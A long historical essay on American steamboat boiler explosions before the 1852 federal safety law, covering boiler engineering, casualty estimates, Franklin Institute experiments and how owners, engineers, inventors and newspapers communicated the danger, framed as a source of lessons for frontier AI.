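# How the steamboat industry discussed boiler explosions before federal safety law, and which lessons hold for frontier AI

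## Steamboats, boilers and the first federal safety law

From the 1810s until the railways arrived in the 1850s, steamboats were the main way to move people and goods through the interior of the United States. Their boilers exploded often, mostly on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers. Congress responded with a weak safety law in 1838, which historians commonly treat as the start of federal safety regulation, and a much stronger one in 1852. The explosions raised the questions of what the people who build and run a powerful machine tell everyone else about its dangers, and what it takes for a government to step in. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same questions again.

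*The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) explains that before steam, unpowered barges could carry freight and passengers down these rivers at a reasonable cost, but nothing could bring them back up against the current. Steamboats could carry both in either direction, and the settlements west of the Appalachians came to depend on them.

### How a western boiler worked

Western steamboats needed powerful but light engines because the rivers were fast and shallow. Eastern boats, on calmer water, used massive engines that worked at 4 to 8 pounds of steam pressure per square inch (psi). Western builders turned to the high-pressure engine, which was light, cheap and easy to repair. According to Bernhardt, it ran at 50 to 125 psi at first and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s. Eastern boats blew up too. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi,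 1994), an economic study of steamboat safety, cites a House committee that counted more injuries from low-pressure than from high-pressure boilers up to 1832.

The boiler was an iron drum lying on its side. Langlois and colleagues give the typical size as 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls of quarter-inch wrought iron, and a large boat had as many as seven of them side by side. Hot gases from a firebox at one end ran back under the drum, heating the water from below. They then returned through two flues, tubes that ran the length of the boiler inside the water, and heated it from within before going up the chimneys.

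The flue also put hot iron in the middle of the boiler. A flue stays close to the temperature of the water around it, because the water carries heat away as fast as the gases bring it. Once the water drops below the top of the flue, the exposed metal has nothing to cool it and can glow red, soften and give way. Bernhardt puts the usual depth of water over the flues of a steamboat boiler at one inch, against six or seven inches in low-pressure boilers and about fourteen in a locomotive. In a typical-sized steamboat boiler, that inch amounts to 70 gallons at most.

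A feed pump replaced the water that left the boiler as steam. For most of the period the main engine drove this pump, so the pump stopped when the paddle wheels did. Crews kept the fire burning at landings because letting the steam drop and raising it again would have taken time at every stop. The steam that the engine was no longer using could blow off through the safety valve, but then the water level sank with no pump to restore it. If someone had held the valve shut, the steam stayed in the boiler and the pressure climbed.

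Langlois and colleagues note that the great majority of explosions happened at or near docks, and the famous ones fit this pattern. The *Helen McGregor* was about to leave the Memphis waterfront in February 1830. The *Moselle* was edging away from a raft above Cincinnati in April 1838, just after taking on a party of immigrants. The *Knoxville* was lying at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850 when two of its four boilers burst. The blast threw the other two in opposite directions, one into the ladies' cabin of another steamer, and the ship's iron safe flew over two boats and hit a third. People on the river knew that low water in the boilers and explosions went together, though they argued for decades about why. The mechanical fix was the "doctor", a feed pump that could run while the boat stood still, but it spread widely only in the years just before 1852.

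The safety valve was a lid over a hole in the boiler, held down by a weight. When the steam pushed harder than the weight, the lid rose and steam escaped. Adding weight raised the pressure at which this happened. Campbell wrote in *The New Steamboat Law at the West*, a November 1852 letter from Louisville to *Scientific American*, that there had been no limit until that year, and that crews who did not want to be beaten would hang extra weight on the valves. Racing was only part of the reason. Bernhardt points out that a boat short of power in a swift current could hit the bank or another vessel, so engineers wanted a reserve of steam and disliked any device that reduced it.

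Steamboat engineers also had poor instruments. To find the water level, they opened small taps at different heights on the boiler and watched whether water or steam came out. Glass tubes that showed the level directly became practical only around 1850, and American inventors patented almost no steam-pressure gauges before 1850.

### How much strength the iron had to spare

A short calculation gives a sense of the margin. Imagine slicing the drum lengthwise into two halves. For each inch of its length, the steam pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter. Two edges of plate, one on each side, hold them together. The stress in the wall is therefore

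stress = (pressure × diameter) ÷ (2 × plate thickness).

In a 42-inch boiler made of quarter-inch iron, steam at 110 psi puts a stress of 110 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 9,240 pounds, on every square inch of metal. At 200 psi, the stress is 16,800 pounds. The U.S. Congress used this boiler as the standard when it set a pressure limit in 1852, and allowed it 110 psi when new.

The best contemporary figures for what such iron could bear are British. William Fairbairn tore plates apart with a weighted lever and reported in *An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates* (1850) that they broke at about 50,000 pounds per square inch. A boiler's joints were weaker than its plates because the rivet holes removed metal where the joint carried the load. Fairbairn wrote in 1838 that many people still believed a well-riveted joint to be stronger than the plate. In his tests, a joint with a single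 row of rivets had 56 percent of the plate's strength, and one with a double row had 70 percent. A single-riveted seam would therefore break at about 28,000 pounds per square inch.

His samples also varied. The weakest plate broke at 43,805, which would reduce the strength of a single-riveted seam to roughly 24,500. Bernhardt says the walls of western boilers ranged from three-sixteenths to a quarter of an inch thick. The table below divides the strength of the seam by the stress on it, so a result of 1 means the boiler bursts.

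| Steam pressure | Plate thickness | Stress in the wall (pounds per square inch) | Margin, average iron | Margin, weakest iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 psi | 1/4 inch | 9,240 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 psi | 1/4 inch | 16,800 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 200 psi | 3/16 inch | 22,400 | 1.25 | 1.1 |

According to Bernhardt, river steamboats in the early 1850s usually ran their boilers at 175 to 200 psi. A sound new boiler would hold at that pressure, but a thin one made of poor iron had almost no spare strength to allow for a crack at a rivet hole, a bad patch or a few years of rust. Some boilers had plate so thin that their sides visibly moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed. Fairbairn's plates came from British mills, so the margins on the Ohio may have been larger or smaller than these.

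Wrought iron at a red heat has less than half its cold strength, so a seam that holds 28,000 pounds when cold would hold under 14,000, less than the 16,800-pound load at 200 psi. The formula also overstates the strength of the flues, the parts most likely to overheat. Steam presses on a flue from outside, and a tube under outside pressure buckles at a pressure far below what would crush the metal. By a rule that engineers later adopted, a flue's resistance to collapse is proportional to the square of its thickness, so a flue of three-sixteenths-inch iron has only 56 percent of the resistance of a quarter-inch one. When a flue collapsed, scalding water and steam poured from the boiler onto anyone nearby. Bernhardt reports that such accidents were very common and often killed from one to twenty people.

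When the outer shell split, the result was far more violent. Water under pressure stays liquid well above its normal boiling point, so if the shell opens, much of the water turns to steam almost at once. Bernhardt repeats an estimate that a cubic foot of this hot water at 60 or 70 psi holds as much energy as a pound of gunpowder.

### The people on board, and what each of them knew

A steamboat usually belonged to several people. In 1840, about half of the boats had two to four owners and nearly a third had five or more, according to figures that Langlois and colleagues take from the historian Louis Hunter. The owners were often merchants or boatbuilders. Limited-liability companies were rare until the end of the 1850s. The owners put a captain in charge, and in the early years he was typically one of them. He commanded everyone aboard but often had less steamboat experience than the men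 under him.

The pilot, who steered the boat, practised an established craft. Men had been taking keelboats and barges through the same channels long before steam, and writers of the time generally praised pilots' skill. The engineer ran the engine and the boilers, and there was no similar pool of trained men for his job. Some apprenticeships lasted three months, and White (2019) writes in *Blood and Steam* that any man who claimed to understand a boiler could find work on a boat. Some engineers were good and had spent years in machine shops, but as traffic grew, men who accepted lower wages pushed many of them out. The captain could therefore order more steam without being able to judge whether the boiler would withstand it, and the engineer who had to obey might not be able to judge either. Neither needed a federal licence before 1852.

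Passengers could choose their boat but had no other say in any of this. Their saloons and the cheaper deck quarters were directly above or beside the boilers.

Hazard communication here means what the people who make, run or study a dangerous technology tell others about its dangers, and what they leave out. (American workplace rules use the phrase more narrowly, for labels, data sheets and training on dangerous chemicals.) Omissions mattered on steamboats because passengers on the wharf could not see the facts that decided whether a boiler was safe, and different people knew different facts. The ironmaster knew how good the plate was, the boilermaker knew how thick it was and how well the rivets sat, and the engineer knew the water level and the load on the valve.

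People did share some of these facts. Iron plate, for example, could bear a stamp as a sign of its quality, and a buyer who trusted the stamp was relying on hazard communication. Bernhardt records that fraudulent stamping was the chief complaint against the suppliers of bad iron. Crews kept silent about the extra weight on a safety valve, and the people sleeping overhead did not know about it. Campbell writes frankly in his letter about weighting the valves, but he mentions it only in passing, while explaining that the new law would make the fastest boats slower.

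### Traffic and deaths

Passenger travel by steamboat grew very quickly. For the western rivers, Langlois and colleagues give totals of 31 million passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile) in 1825, 385 million in 1838 and 1,420 million in 1852, when crews travelled another 616 million miles. Between 1825 and 1852, the tonnage of the boats rose about fourteenfold while passenger-miles rose about forty-six-fold, so passenger-miles per ton more than tripled. Some of that increase came from crowding. A boiler that burst in 1850 was likely to have more people near it than one that burst in 1825, which is one reason the number of explosions and the number of deaths need not move together. Whether travel became safer per mile is disputed.

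Nobody knows how many people the explosions killed, but a reasonable range is about 2,200 to 3,300 up to 1848. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who watched the *Knoxville* blow up, compiled a list of 233 explosions between 1818 and 1848 that killed 2,563 people, and sent it to the Commissioner of Patents. Bernhardt reports that in 1993 the economist David Denault counted 2,221 deaths over roughly the same years. Langlois and colleagues quote a higher estimate from Hunter of 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848. Hunter also estimated that steamboat accidents of every kind killed at most 7,000 people up to 1853. Bernhardt attributes about 72 percent of that total to explosions, but that would mean some 5,000 deaths, far more than the other counts. The 7,000 is useful only as an upper limit for all accidents.

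The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and some include the wounded. Haldeman's list is sometimes quoted as 4,660, which is the killed and wounded combined. Much of the difference, though, comes from individual disasters whose dead no one could count. For the *Moselle*, White gives 81 dead and Langlois and colleagues give 151. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in the magazine Invention & Technology, reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies over 180 dead. Figures for the *Helen McGregor* range from about 40 to about 60. Many victims drowned after the blast threw them into the river, and the badly scalded could take days to die, by which time the newspapers had printed their totals. The schedule of steam-vessel accidents that the U.S. Congress published in 1840 lists some casualties as "Unknown". Modern historians started from those newspapers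 and government lists, and Denault corrected them against directories of lost vessels.

Invention & Technology counts 185 steamboat boiler explosions on western waters in the three decades after 1816 and 45 in the rest of the country.

### From Fulton's boat to the second law

- 1807: Robert Fulton launches the first commercially successful steamboat, on the Hudson River in New York.
- 1811–12: Fulton's *New Orleans*, the first steamboat on the Mississippi, leaves Pittsburgh in the autumn and reaches its namesake city in January.
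- 1816: The *Washington*, whose flat hull and light engine set the pattern for western boats, suffers the first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat, near Marietta, Ohio.
- 1817: Philadelphia's city council appoints a panel on boiler safety, and the state legislature ignores its advice. (Bernhardt dates the inquiry to 1824.)
- 1824: The Supreme Court, in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, breaks a steamboat monopoly in New York and upholds the power of Congress over navigation between states. The *Aetna* explodes in New York harbor and kills 13. A bill on high-pressure engines dies in the House.
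- 1826: Alabama becomes the first state to require steamboat inspection.
- 1830: The *Helen McGregor* explodes. The Treasury agrees to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts.
- 1836: The Institute sends Congress its report on explosions.
- 1838: The *Moselle* explodes in April, and Congress passes the first steamboat safety act in July.
- 1852: Congress passes the second act on August 30.

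### Was the 1838 law the first of its kind?

Congress passed safety rules before the 1838 Act, so Langlois and colleagues are wrong to call it, without qualification, the first federal safety regulation. In 1790 Congress required larger merchant ships bound abroad to carry a medicine chest, and it let the crew of a leaky ship ask a judge to order a survey of the vessel. The Steerage Act of 1819 regulated private businesses to keep passengers alive. It limited passenger ships crossing the ocean to two passengers for every five tons, fined captains and owners for each person over the limit, and set how much water and food a ship leaving for Europe had to carry.

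The Vaccine Act of 1813 is a weaker counterexample. It let the president appoint an agent to preserve genuine smallpox vaccine and send it, free of postage, to anyone who asked. Congress was plainly worried about the safety of a medical product, but the Act placed no duty on private suppliers. Congress repealed it in 1822, after the agent had sent out smallpox by mistake. Congress had also legislated about steamboats before 1838, but that act, passed in 1812, dealt with their enrolment and licensing, which was a matter of customs papers.

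None of these earlier laws covered machinery. The Steerage Act regulated crowding and provisions, and the 1790 law required a survey of a ship only if its crew complained. In 1838 Congress for the first time ordered routine inspection of privately owned machines because they might kill people, and placed safety duties on the owners and crews who ran them. This was a first only for the U.S. federal government. Alabama had required inspection twelve years earlier, and French law already prescribed safety devices for steamboat boilers when the Franklin Institute began its experiments.

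## What owners, engineers, passengers and newspapers said about the danger

Americans learned about exploding boilers from newspapers, coroners' inquests, engineers' letters, pamphlets, petitions and the answers steamboat men gave the government. Most of the people who spoke had something to protect or sell, and they mixed warnings about dangers people could still avoid, explanations of the physical causes of explosions, blame for individuals' conduct, and sales claims for boats or devices.

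Writing that an engineer had let the water run low both explained the explosion and blamed the engineer. It warned the next passenger only if he could find out, before boarding, how much water was in his boat's boiler.

### Newspapers and inquests

News of an explosion could take weeks to spread, and details changed along the way. When the *Caledonia*'s boiler burst below New Madrid, Missouri, on 18 April 1830, another steamer carried the news to Pittsburgh. A letter written there, dated 30 April, appeared in a New York newspaper on 7 May. It gave the date of the accident as about 22 April, said the boat had "burnt a boiler", and reported that two of the crew had died. US Deadly Events puts the death toll at 10 or 11 in *1830 — Apr 18, steamer Caledonia boiler explosion*.

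Reporters depended on survivors and the crews of other boats, so the trade supplied much of what the public read. After the *Kate Fleming* exploded on the Ohio in October 1850, another steamboat's clerk, who had been aboard the *Kate Fleming* and escaped in a skiff, provided the list of victims. The list gives the first clerk's name and home county but identifies a fireman and a deckhand only by their jobs. The newspaper added that people thought a lack of water in the boilers had caused the explosion. Ten days after the explosion, according to US Deadly Events, another editor said he could hardly open a paper without finding some awful steamboat disaster.

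Some writers blamed individuals on the evidence of the wreckage alone. The *Augusta* exploded north of Natchez in December 1838. James Lloyd's 1856 steamboat directory, as quoted by US Deadly Events, treats the boiler fragments on her deck as proof of "culpable negligence on the part of the engineer". Fragments can show that iron overheated or tore, but not whether the pump had failed or who had ordered more steam.

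In about December 1850, while a Senate committee was working on a new law, one newspaper editorial called members of Congress "criminally culpable" for the delay. The writer also objected to the word "casualties", because he thought the deaths came from a criminal disregard for life. Letters to the editor need to be read with more caution, because Bernhardt found that letters from the "citizens of" some western city usually came from steamboat owners, merchants or members of engineers' associations.

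In an inquest, a coroner and jury had the narrower task of establishing how someone had died. Jurors who knew nothing about boilers relied on engineers to explain what had happened. After a later explosion, on the warship *Chenango* in 1864, the coroner of Kings County, New York, asked the Navy to send its engineer-in-chief and several other engineers to testify. An inquest could produce sworn evidence, which a newspaper could not, but it covered a single explosion and took place only after people had died.

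The men who best understood the danger also had the most to lose by discussing it. When the new packet *St. Louis* collapsed a flue in May 1850, her engineer was tried for manslaughter and acquitted. The boat never made a profit afterwards, according to Lloyd's account in US Deadly Events.

### Engineers' letters

Some of the frankest writing appeared in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, the magazine of the society that ran the federal boiler experiments. Thomas Bakewell wrote from Cincinnati in November 1830 that explosions had become more frequent because engineers were running the same boilers at higher pressure. He explained that a boiler can make only so much steam in a minute, so an engine that admits steam for the whole stroke of the piston uses it quickly and keeps the pressure down. Engineers had begun to fit cams that shut the steam off early in the stroke and let it expand,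 or to "pinch" the flow at the throttle. Each stroke then used less steam, so the pressure in the boiler could rise higher.

This was a good explanation, and an engineer could have treated it as a warning, but a passenger could do nothing with it. John Cassedy's letter in the same journal in 1830 was closer to pure blame. Cassedy wrote that one captain, when another boat overtook him, jumped on his safety valve and swore that he would "beat her, or else blow up".

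### Sales claims

Inventors preferred to make their case in pamphlets. In 1850 Cadwallader Evans of Pittsburgh, who held the patent on a "safety guard", published a treatise on the causes of boiler explosions. The guard used a fusible alloy, a metal mixture made to melt at a chosen temperature, to alert the engineer when the boiler overheated. Evans may have been sincere, but he had a commercial reason to favour theories that explosions began with overheating. Bernhardt puts the price of safety devices at between tens of dollars and $150 or more, and describes owners, captains and crews as short of money.

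Owners mainly advertised speed. The Howard Steamboat Museum's *For Profit and Glory* describes newspapers full of advertisements that each hailed a boat as the fastest on the river. Other owners advertised safety, including a line of packets between Pittsburgh and Cincinnati that claimed to have carried two million people in six years without injuring any of them. If true, the claim was useful evidence about the line's safety, but it included no facts about the boilers.

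Some owners advertised their boats as low-pressure, which made them sound safer than they were. A low-pressure engine had a condenser, which turned used steam back into water and left a partial vacuum that helped move the piston. Bernhardt, drawing on Hunter, reports that western crews gradually raised the pressure in these engines to medium levels and sometimes disconnected the condenser altogether. Low-pressure boilers also had a worse injury record than high-pressure ones up to 1832.

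### Petitions

People with very different interests sent Congress petitions, called memorials. Steamboat owners in Louisville sent one on boiler explosions, which the House printed in 1838 as the *Memorial of the owners of steamboats and others, of Louisville, Kentucky*. The *Memorial on Steam-Boat Accidents*, sent from St. Louis and held in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, asked for laws on the qualifications of engineers and pilots and on the responsibilities of owners. Its signers called themselves citizens, but they included firms such as Chouteau & Vallé and Smith, Brothers & Co. Merchants had cargo on the boats, and the petition asked Congress to protect both "Lives and Property".

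Passengers also petitioned, though they left records less often. In March 1848, G. R. Cox and 94 other passengers signed a petition aboard the *Yorktown* on the Mississippi, and the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce reported on it a month later.

### The Treasury asks the industry

Between 1830 and 1832, the Treasury sent out circulars asking steamboat men what they knew about explosions. The House printed the results in 1832 as House Report 478, the 196-page *Reports and documents upon the subject of the explosions of steamboat boilers*. A House committee also questioned survivors. One passenger from the *Helen McGregor* said about 33 people had died. US Deadly Events lists that figure alongside later estimates of up to 60.

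Owners and captains were less forthcoming. The surveyor Charles Kinsey visited them in New York in 1831, without success. The returns that reached the Treasury were incomplete.

Their silence is easy to understand, because no federal safety law obliged them to reply and an honest answer about steam pressure could have helped a rival, an injured passenger's lawyer or a congressman drafting a bill. The missing answers also made the rest harder to use. If careful captains replied and those who weighted their safety valves did not, the replies would make steamboats look safer than they were.

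William Redfield, an opponent of regulation and the agent of a New York steam navigation company, wrote a *Letter to the secretary of the Treasury* that ran to 39 pages in a revised edition. He also compiled the list of explosions that the House committee printed in 1832, and estimated that they had killed about 300 people nationwide. Some of the figures he gave Congress came from newspaper reports, and he admitted that he might have missed smaller accidents.

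Redfield explained how he arrived at his numbers, but he chose them to reassure. He wrote that only one of 25 people killed on New York steamboats was a passenger. That count left out the explosions on the *Aetna* and the *Chief Justice Marshall*, which he acknowledged were among the deadlier ones. He also guessed that lightning killed far more people each year than steamboat accidents did.

The Treasury still lacked information when Congress passed its first safety act. Days later, on 12 July 1838, the Treasury issued another circular asking about steam engines.

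### Thomas Haldeman and the *Knoxville*

In December 1850, Captain Thomas Haldeman had just ordered his engineer to take the *Yorktown* away from a New Orleans wharf when the *Knoxville* exploded nearby. He heard two loud bangs and felt the blast. Another boat, the *Martha Washington*, stood between them and took most of the damage, but bricks fell through the *Yorktown*'s upper deck. Haldeman went out onto the wharf to see the wreck by moonlight, then moved his boat downstream to escape the fire. He wrote that he would never forget the "awful shrieks and cries for help" from scalded people in the river.

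Other accounts differ from his in the details. The Morning News, a Georgia paper, reprinted reports from New Orleans on 25 December in which the *Knoxville*'s safe flew over the *Yorktown* and landed on another boat almost undamaged. The reporter wrote that painful rumours were circulating and that he would wait for the facts. *Explosion of the Knoxville*, from Lloyd's directory, describes a boiler that passed over a crowd and knocked down two piles of flour barrels. Lloyd wrote that the flues of "both boilers" collapsed, as if the boat had only two. Haldeman counted four boilers and said that two burst, collapsing the flues of the outer two. He was there and knew boilers, so his version is probably the best of the three on this point.

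Haldeman's explanation of the cause was weaker. He wrote that on the day of the explosion a boy had come aboard the *Knoxville* selling Evans's pamphlet, and the engineer had turned him away, saying that he understood his business. Haldeman thought that too many engineers believed they had nothing to learn from books. He may have been right about engineers in general, but the engineer's refusal to buy the pamphlet does not show that he let the boiler run dry. Haldeman also asked for a federal law requiring owners to carry Evans's guard, and said that he would stand over a set of boilers fitted with it and defy anyone to blow them up. Bernhardt judges that the guard apparently did not work well.

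The same letter contains an eyewitness report, a warning that explosions would continue, blame for a particular engineer and an endorsement that any inventor would have welcomed as advertising. Haldeman plainly meant all of it. He had nearly lost his boat, and within a week newspapers had printed his figures on earlier explosions.

Haldeman could also be candid because the boat was not his and the man he blamed was an engineer rather than a captain. Bakewell wrote about the habits of engineers as a group, and Cassedy about another man's recklessness. Each told the public something true and useful about what happened on steamboats, but none described a danger on a boat for which he was responsible. Passengers most needed that kind of information, which Kinsey failed to get.

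### The *Moselle* in several versions

The *Moselle* made her first trip on 1 April 1838, and the press praised her for three weeks. On 12 April the Washington National Intelligencer reprinted an account of a civic excursion, with a handsome meal on board. On 21 April The Cincinnati Chronicle, in *Steam Boat Moselle*, announced that she had come from St. Louis in 72 hours, "the most rapid running" its editors had seen on western waters. She had also covered the 110 miles from Portsmouth in 7 hours 35 minutes, or about 14.5 miles an hour, compared with about 12 for an ordinary boat going downstream. The notice called her captain a gentleman "well calculated to give satisfaction". Though a news item, it worked as an advertisement, and speed was the only measure of quality it gave.

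Four days later all four of the *Moselle*'s boilers burst at once. People on the bank could tell from the sound that the steam was unusually high, and there was a rumour that the captain meant to beat a boat that had just left. In the version White takes from Lloyd's directory, one man left the *Moselle* in protest before she sailed. White cautions that Lloyd gives no sources and seems slightly sensational. If the story is true, the man's only warning was what any passenger could see and hear that day.

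The next reports dealt with the dead. The Cincinnati Daily Gazette of 30 April noted that several people aboard had not been on the register. It also described the face of a man whose head had been found at the wreck, hoping that his friends would recognise him. Someone remembered him as a naval officer in uniform but had never learned his name. A published list gave 81 killed, 55 missing, 13 badly wounded and 117 saved. Much of the disagreement among later historians comes from whom they count. The figure of 81 deaths includes only the confirmed dead, while the figure of about 150 assumes that nearly all the missing died and adds some unregistered passengers.

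On 26 April, the day after the explosion, the mayor of Cincinnati presided over a public meeting that condemned steamboat operators for carelessness and called on Congress to act. The citizens blamed the operators before anyone had investigated the explosion. They appointed a committee that same day to find its cause and suggest how to prevent another.

The committee gave the technical work to Dr. John Locke. Its 76-page *Report of the committee appointed by the citizens of Cincinnati* includes an eyewitness account and a long scientific discussion. According to ABAA, an antiquarian booksellers' association, Locke listed faulty construction among the causes. Brockman, a historian of the steamboat debates, groups the report with scientists' responses to the Franklin Institute's work. The committee chose a frontispiece showing a "New Spring Manometer", a pressure gauge that Locke had proposed.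 Locke therefore had some personal interest in the matter, although crews badly needed a reliable gauge.

Later writers mostly returned to blaming the captain, Isaac Perrin, and accepted the motive that had been rumoured on the riverbank. Howe wrote in *Steamboat Moselle* that Perrin had "madly held on to all the steam that he could create" to show off the boat's speed and overtake another. Ohio Memory's *The Steamboat Moselle Disaster* also says Perrin decided to keep the boilers at full steam during the stop.

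Locke and Howe could both be right. Holding in the steam increased the load on the metal and faulty construction weakened it, so a better boiler might have survived the same pressure. The remedy depended on the cause. A more sensible captain would have been enough if Perrin's vanity was the whole cause. But if the boilers were badly made, the boilermaker and the owners were also at fault, and other boats might have had the same defect.

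Perrin died in the blast and never gave his side, but after an explosion the same month some steamboat men lived long enough to give theirs. A flue collapsed on the *Oronoko* above Vicksburg after she had stopped for about five minutes to pick up passengers, killing between 50 and 100 people. The Vicksburg *Sentinel* reported that her captain, who was sending out a small boat for passengers at the time, was not to blame. The engineer lived for perhaps an hour and said the water and steam had both been safe. Some of the officers believed the boat had blown off steam during the stop, while a man on the bank thought none had escaped. The newspaper also reported that the boilers were six or seven years old and had come from another steamboat, which passengers had little chance of discovering by looking at the new boat.

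### Why passengers still urged captains to race

Bored passengers on long western trips pressed captains to race, and Bernhardt finds no sign that most of them were unusually worried about explosions. According to a committee report that the U.S. Congress printed after the 1838 Act, racing in the West drew little rebuke, even from passengers. Captains also had a commercial reason to race, because the winner reached the next landing first and had the pick of its cargo and travellers.

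The odds help to explain this. Haldeman's list averages about 83 deaths a year, and passengers travelled 385 million miles on western boats in 1838, which gives a risk of death of roughly 1 in 4,700 for a 1,000-mile trip. The estimate is crude and probably too high for passengers, since the list covers the whole country and includes crew. That was a serious risk for one journey, but a traveller could make dozens of trips, some of them involving races, and see nothing go wrong.

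Steamboat men also told the public that racing was safe. Redfield wrote that he knew of no boiler accident that anyone could fairly blame on a race, and suggested that crews watched their engines more closely while racing. He had a point, since few cases were well documented, even though newspapers often made the accusation. Alfred Guthrie, who became a federal inspector at Chicago, told a senator in 1852 that the *Prairie State* explosion was "beyond all question" due to reckless engineers. He added that he understood there had been a race, and that someone had probably shut off the water.

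But Redfield's defence covered only the race itself. The most dangerous moment came before it, when a captain who wanted a fast start held his steam at the landing with the feed pump stopped. An explosion then would not count as a racing accident, though the desire to race had helped cause it. Excess pressure could also burst a boiler no matter how closely the crew watched.

People who blamed explosions on drunk or reckless officers gave passengers another reason for confidence, because a passenger whose captain looked sober and careful could conclude that he had little to fear. Travellers often heard that they should choose a boat with a good reputation, which was sensible advice if the reputation rested on years without an accident. The *Moselle*, however, had earned its good reputation in three weeks by being fast.

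Frightened passengers found it hard to object in front of the others, and moved as far from the boilers as they could. But many on the *Moselle* had gone to the forward deck to enjoy speeding past the city. Most of those aboard were emigrants travelling on deck, and many spoke only German, so even a clear warning in the Cincinnati papers would not have reached them.

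## What caused explosions, and how the Franklin Institute tested the theories

People who worked on steamboats knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but they disagreed about why. An engineer who found his water low had to act quickly, and depending on the theory he believed, he might pump in cold water, open the safety valve, or leave both alone and put out the fire. Different people were also at fault under different theories, so owners, engineers and boilermakers each had reasons to prefer one over another.

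### The theories and whom they excused

Some people thought hydrogen exploded inside the boiler. Chemists knew that steam gives off hydrogen when it passes over red-hot iron, and Bernhardt records that witnesses described a blue flame just before explosions. Something still had to light the gas, and some suggested lightning. Others thought electricity caused explosions without any gas. An engineer had no instrument that could detect hydrogen and no defence against lightning, so either explanation let him, the captain and the owner treat an explosion as bad luck. The hydrogen theory did at least give crews a reason to keep the iron covered with water.

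Supporters of the "flash" theory thought that water touching red-hot iron would turn to steam faster than any valve could release it. Water could reach the hot iron when the engineer restarted the feed pump after a stop, or when the boat careened, tipping because passengers or cattle had crowded to one side. When the boat tipped, water ran through the connecting pipe from the boilers on the high side to those on the low side. The bare flues on the high side grew hot, and the water came back over them when the boat righted itself.

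James Renwick, a professor at Columbia College in New York, thought that opening the safety valve could have the same effect, because releasing steam lowered the pressure on the water and made it foam up against the hot metal. Alexander Dallas Bache, who ran the Franklin Institute's experiments, took this seriously enough to write in 1831 that opening the valve by hand "may be the very means of producing an explosion". Engineers usually dealt with an overheated boiler by opening the valve or pumping in cool water, and according to the flash theory, both were dangerous. An engineer who had done either could say he had followed normal practice, but he still had to explain why the metal had overheated.

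According to the simpler low-water theory, flues that were no longer covered by water overheated, softened and gave way under ordinary pressure. In 1830 the engineer Eben Lester repaired a boiler that had exploded on a low-pressure boat in New York harbor. He found the iron hard and brittle where the heat had reached it, and blamed a broken feed pump. The remedies were a pump that worked while the boat stood still, better gauges and an engineer who watched them. People who accepted this theory usually blamed the engineer, although an owner who had refused to buy such a pump deserved some of the blame.

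Others thought that a boiler could burst whenever steam pressure exceeded what the iron could bear, even with plenty of water inside. On this theory, whoever had weighted the safety valve or ordered the extra steam was to blame. Invention & Technology reports that western steamboat men rejected the theory and believed that only a sudden increase in pressure caused explosions. That belief suited captains who ran at high pressure all day, because it implied that steady high pressure was harmless.

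Engineers could defend themselves by blaming explosions on bad iron and bad design, which were the fault of the ironmaster, the boilermaker or an owner who had bought cheaply. William Redfield, the steam navigation agent who opposed regulation, thought the answer was to build stronger boilers and hire qualified engineers, whichever theory was true. Bernhardt credits him with more foresight than most of his contemporaries. Redfield's proposal also suited his politics, since owners could do both without action by Congress.

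More than one of these explanations could be true of the same explosion. Low water might weaken a flue that was already thin, and a little extra steam might then collapse it.

### A committee with $1,500

In 1827 the Franklin Institute offered a silver medal for a way to make boilers safer, and nobody won it. In May 1830 the Institute appointed a committee of 17 to investigate explosions. The Institute had just finished an expensive study of waterwheels and did not expect donors to pay for another set of experiments, so the committee planned to rely on questionnaires. That August Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, offered the committee money after reading about it in a newspaper. Bache drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham approved it. According to Langlois and colleagues, historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

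Bache, a great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, was about 24. He had graduated first in his class at West Point and taught natural philosophy and chemistry at the University of Pennsylvania. Bernhardt calls him the committee's chairman, but Invention & Technology names the chemist William Keating as chairman and Bache as supervisor of the experiments.

The Institute had argued that the work needed a public body with motives "beyond suspicion". Its committee included professors, an engine manufacturer, an iron manufacturer and the machinist Matthias Baldwin, who later built locomotives. Bernhardt does not identify any member as a steamboat engineer. The Institute's reports later supported the common view that negligent or incompetent engineers caused many explosions. That may well have been right, but engineers had some reason to distrust it, since manufacturers had helped to judge the causes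 and the men who ran the boilers apparently had not.

The committee hoped to find the causes of explosions and, by ruling out others, to "turn the minds of ingenious men away from false hypotheses".

### Water, hot steam and hot iron

The committee built two small boilers. Invention & Technology describes one as a glass cylinder, 14 inches long and 8 inches across, with brass ends. The other was iron, three feet long and a foot across, and sat in a brick furnace. (Bernhardt mentions a boiler with a glass window.) Separate thermometers measured the temperature of the steam and the water, and the experimenters could compare the gauge's reading with the actual water level.

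They used this equipment to test whether water flashes into steam when it enters a boiler full of very hot steam. Steam above boiling water is normally as hot as the water. Hotter steam can take up more water, and engineers of the time called it "unsaturated". The experimenters injected water into steam in this state, and the pressure fell. The more water they added, "the more considerable was the diminution in the elasticity [pressure] of the steam".

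Modern figures show why. When a pound of steam in a closed boiler cools from 450 to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, it gives up only enough heat to evaporate about 0.04 pounds of cold water. The cooling alone would lower the pressure by about 11 percent, and the new steam offsets only part of that, leaving the pressure 7 or 8 percent lower.

Red-hot iron was more dangerous, because a boiler contained a lot of it and each square foot stored a lot of heat. Walter Johnson, a chemist on the committee, heated samples of iron, plunged them into water and worked out how much steam they made for their weight and temperature. He found that nine pounds of red-hot iron, slightly less than a square foot of quarter-inch boiler plate, produced about one pound of steam. According to Bernhardt, Johnson calculated that in a typical boiler, water returning over red-hot flues after the boat careened could produce a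 pressure of 906 psi. A new boiler of the standard size, with single-riveted seams of average iron, would burst at about 330 psi.

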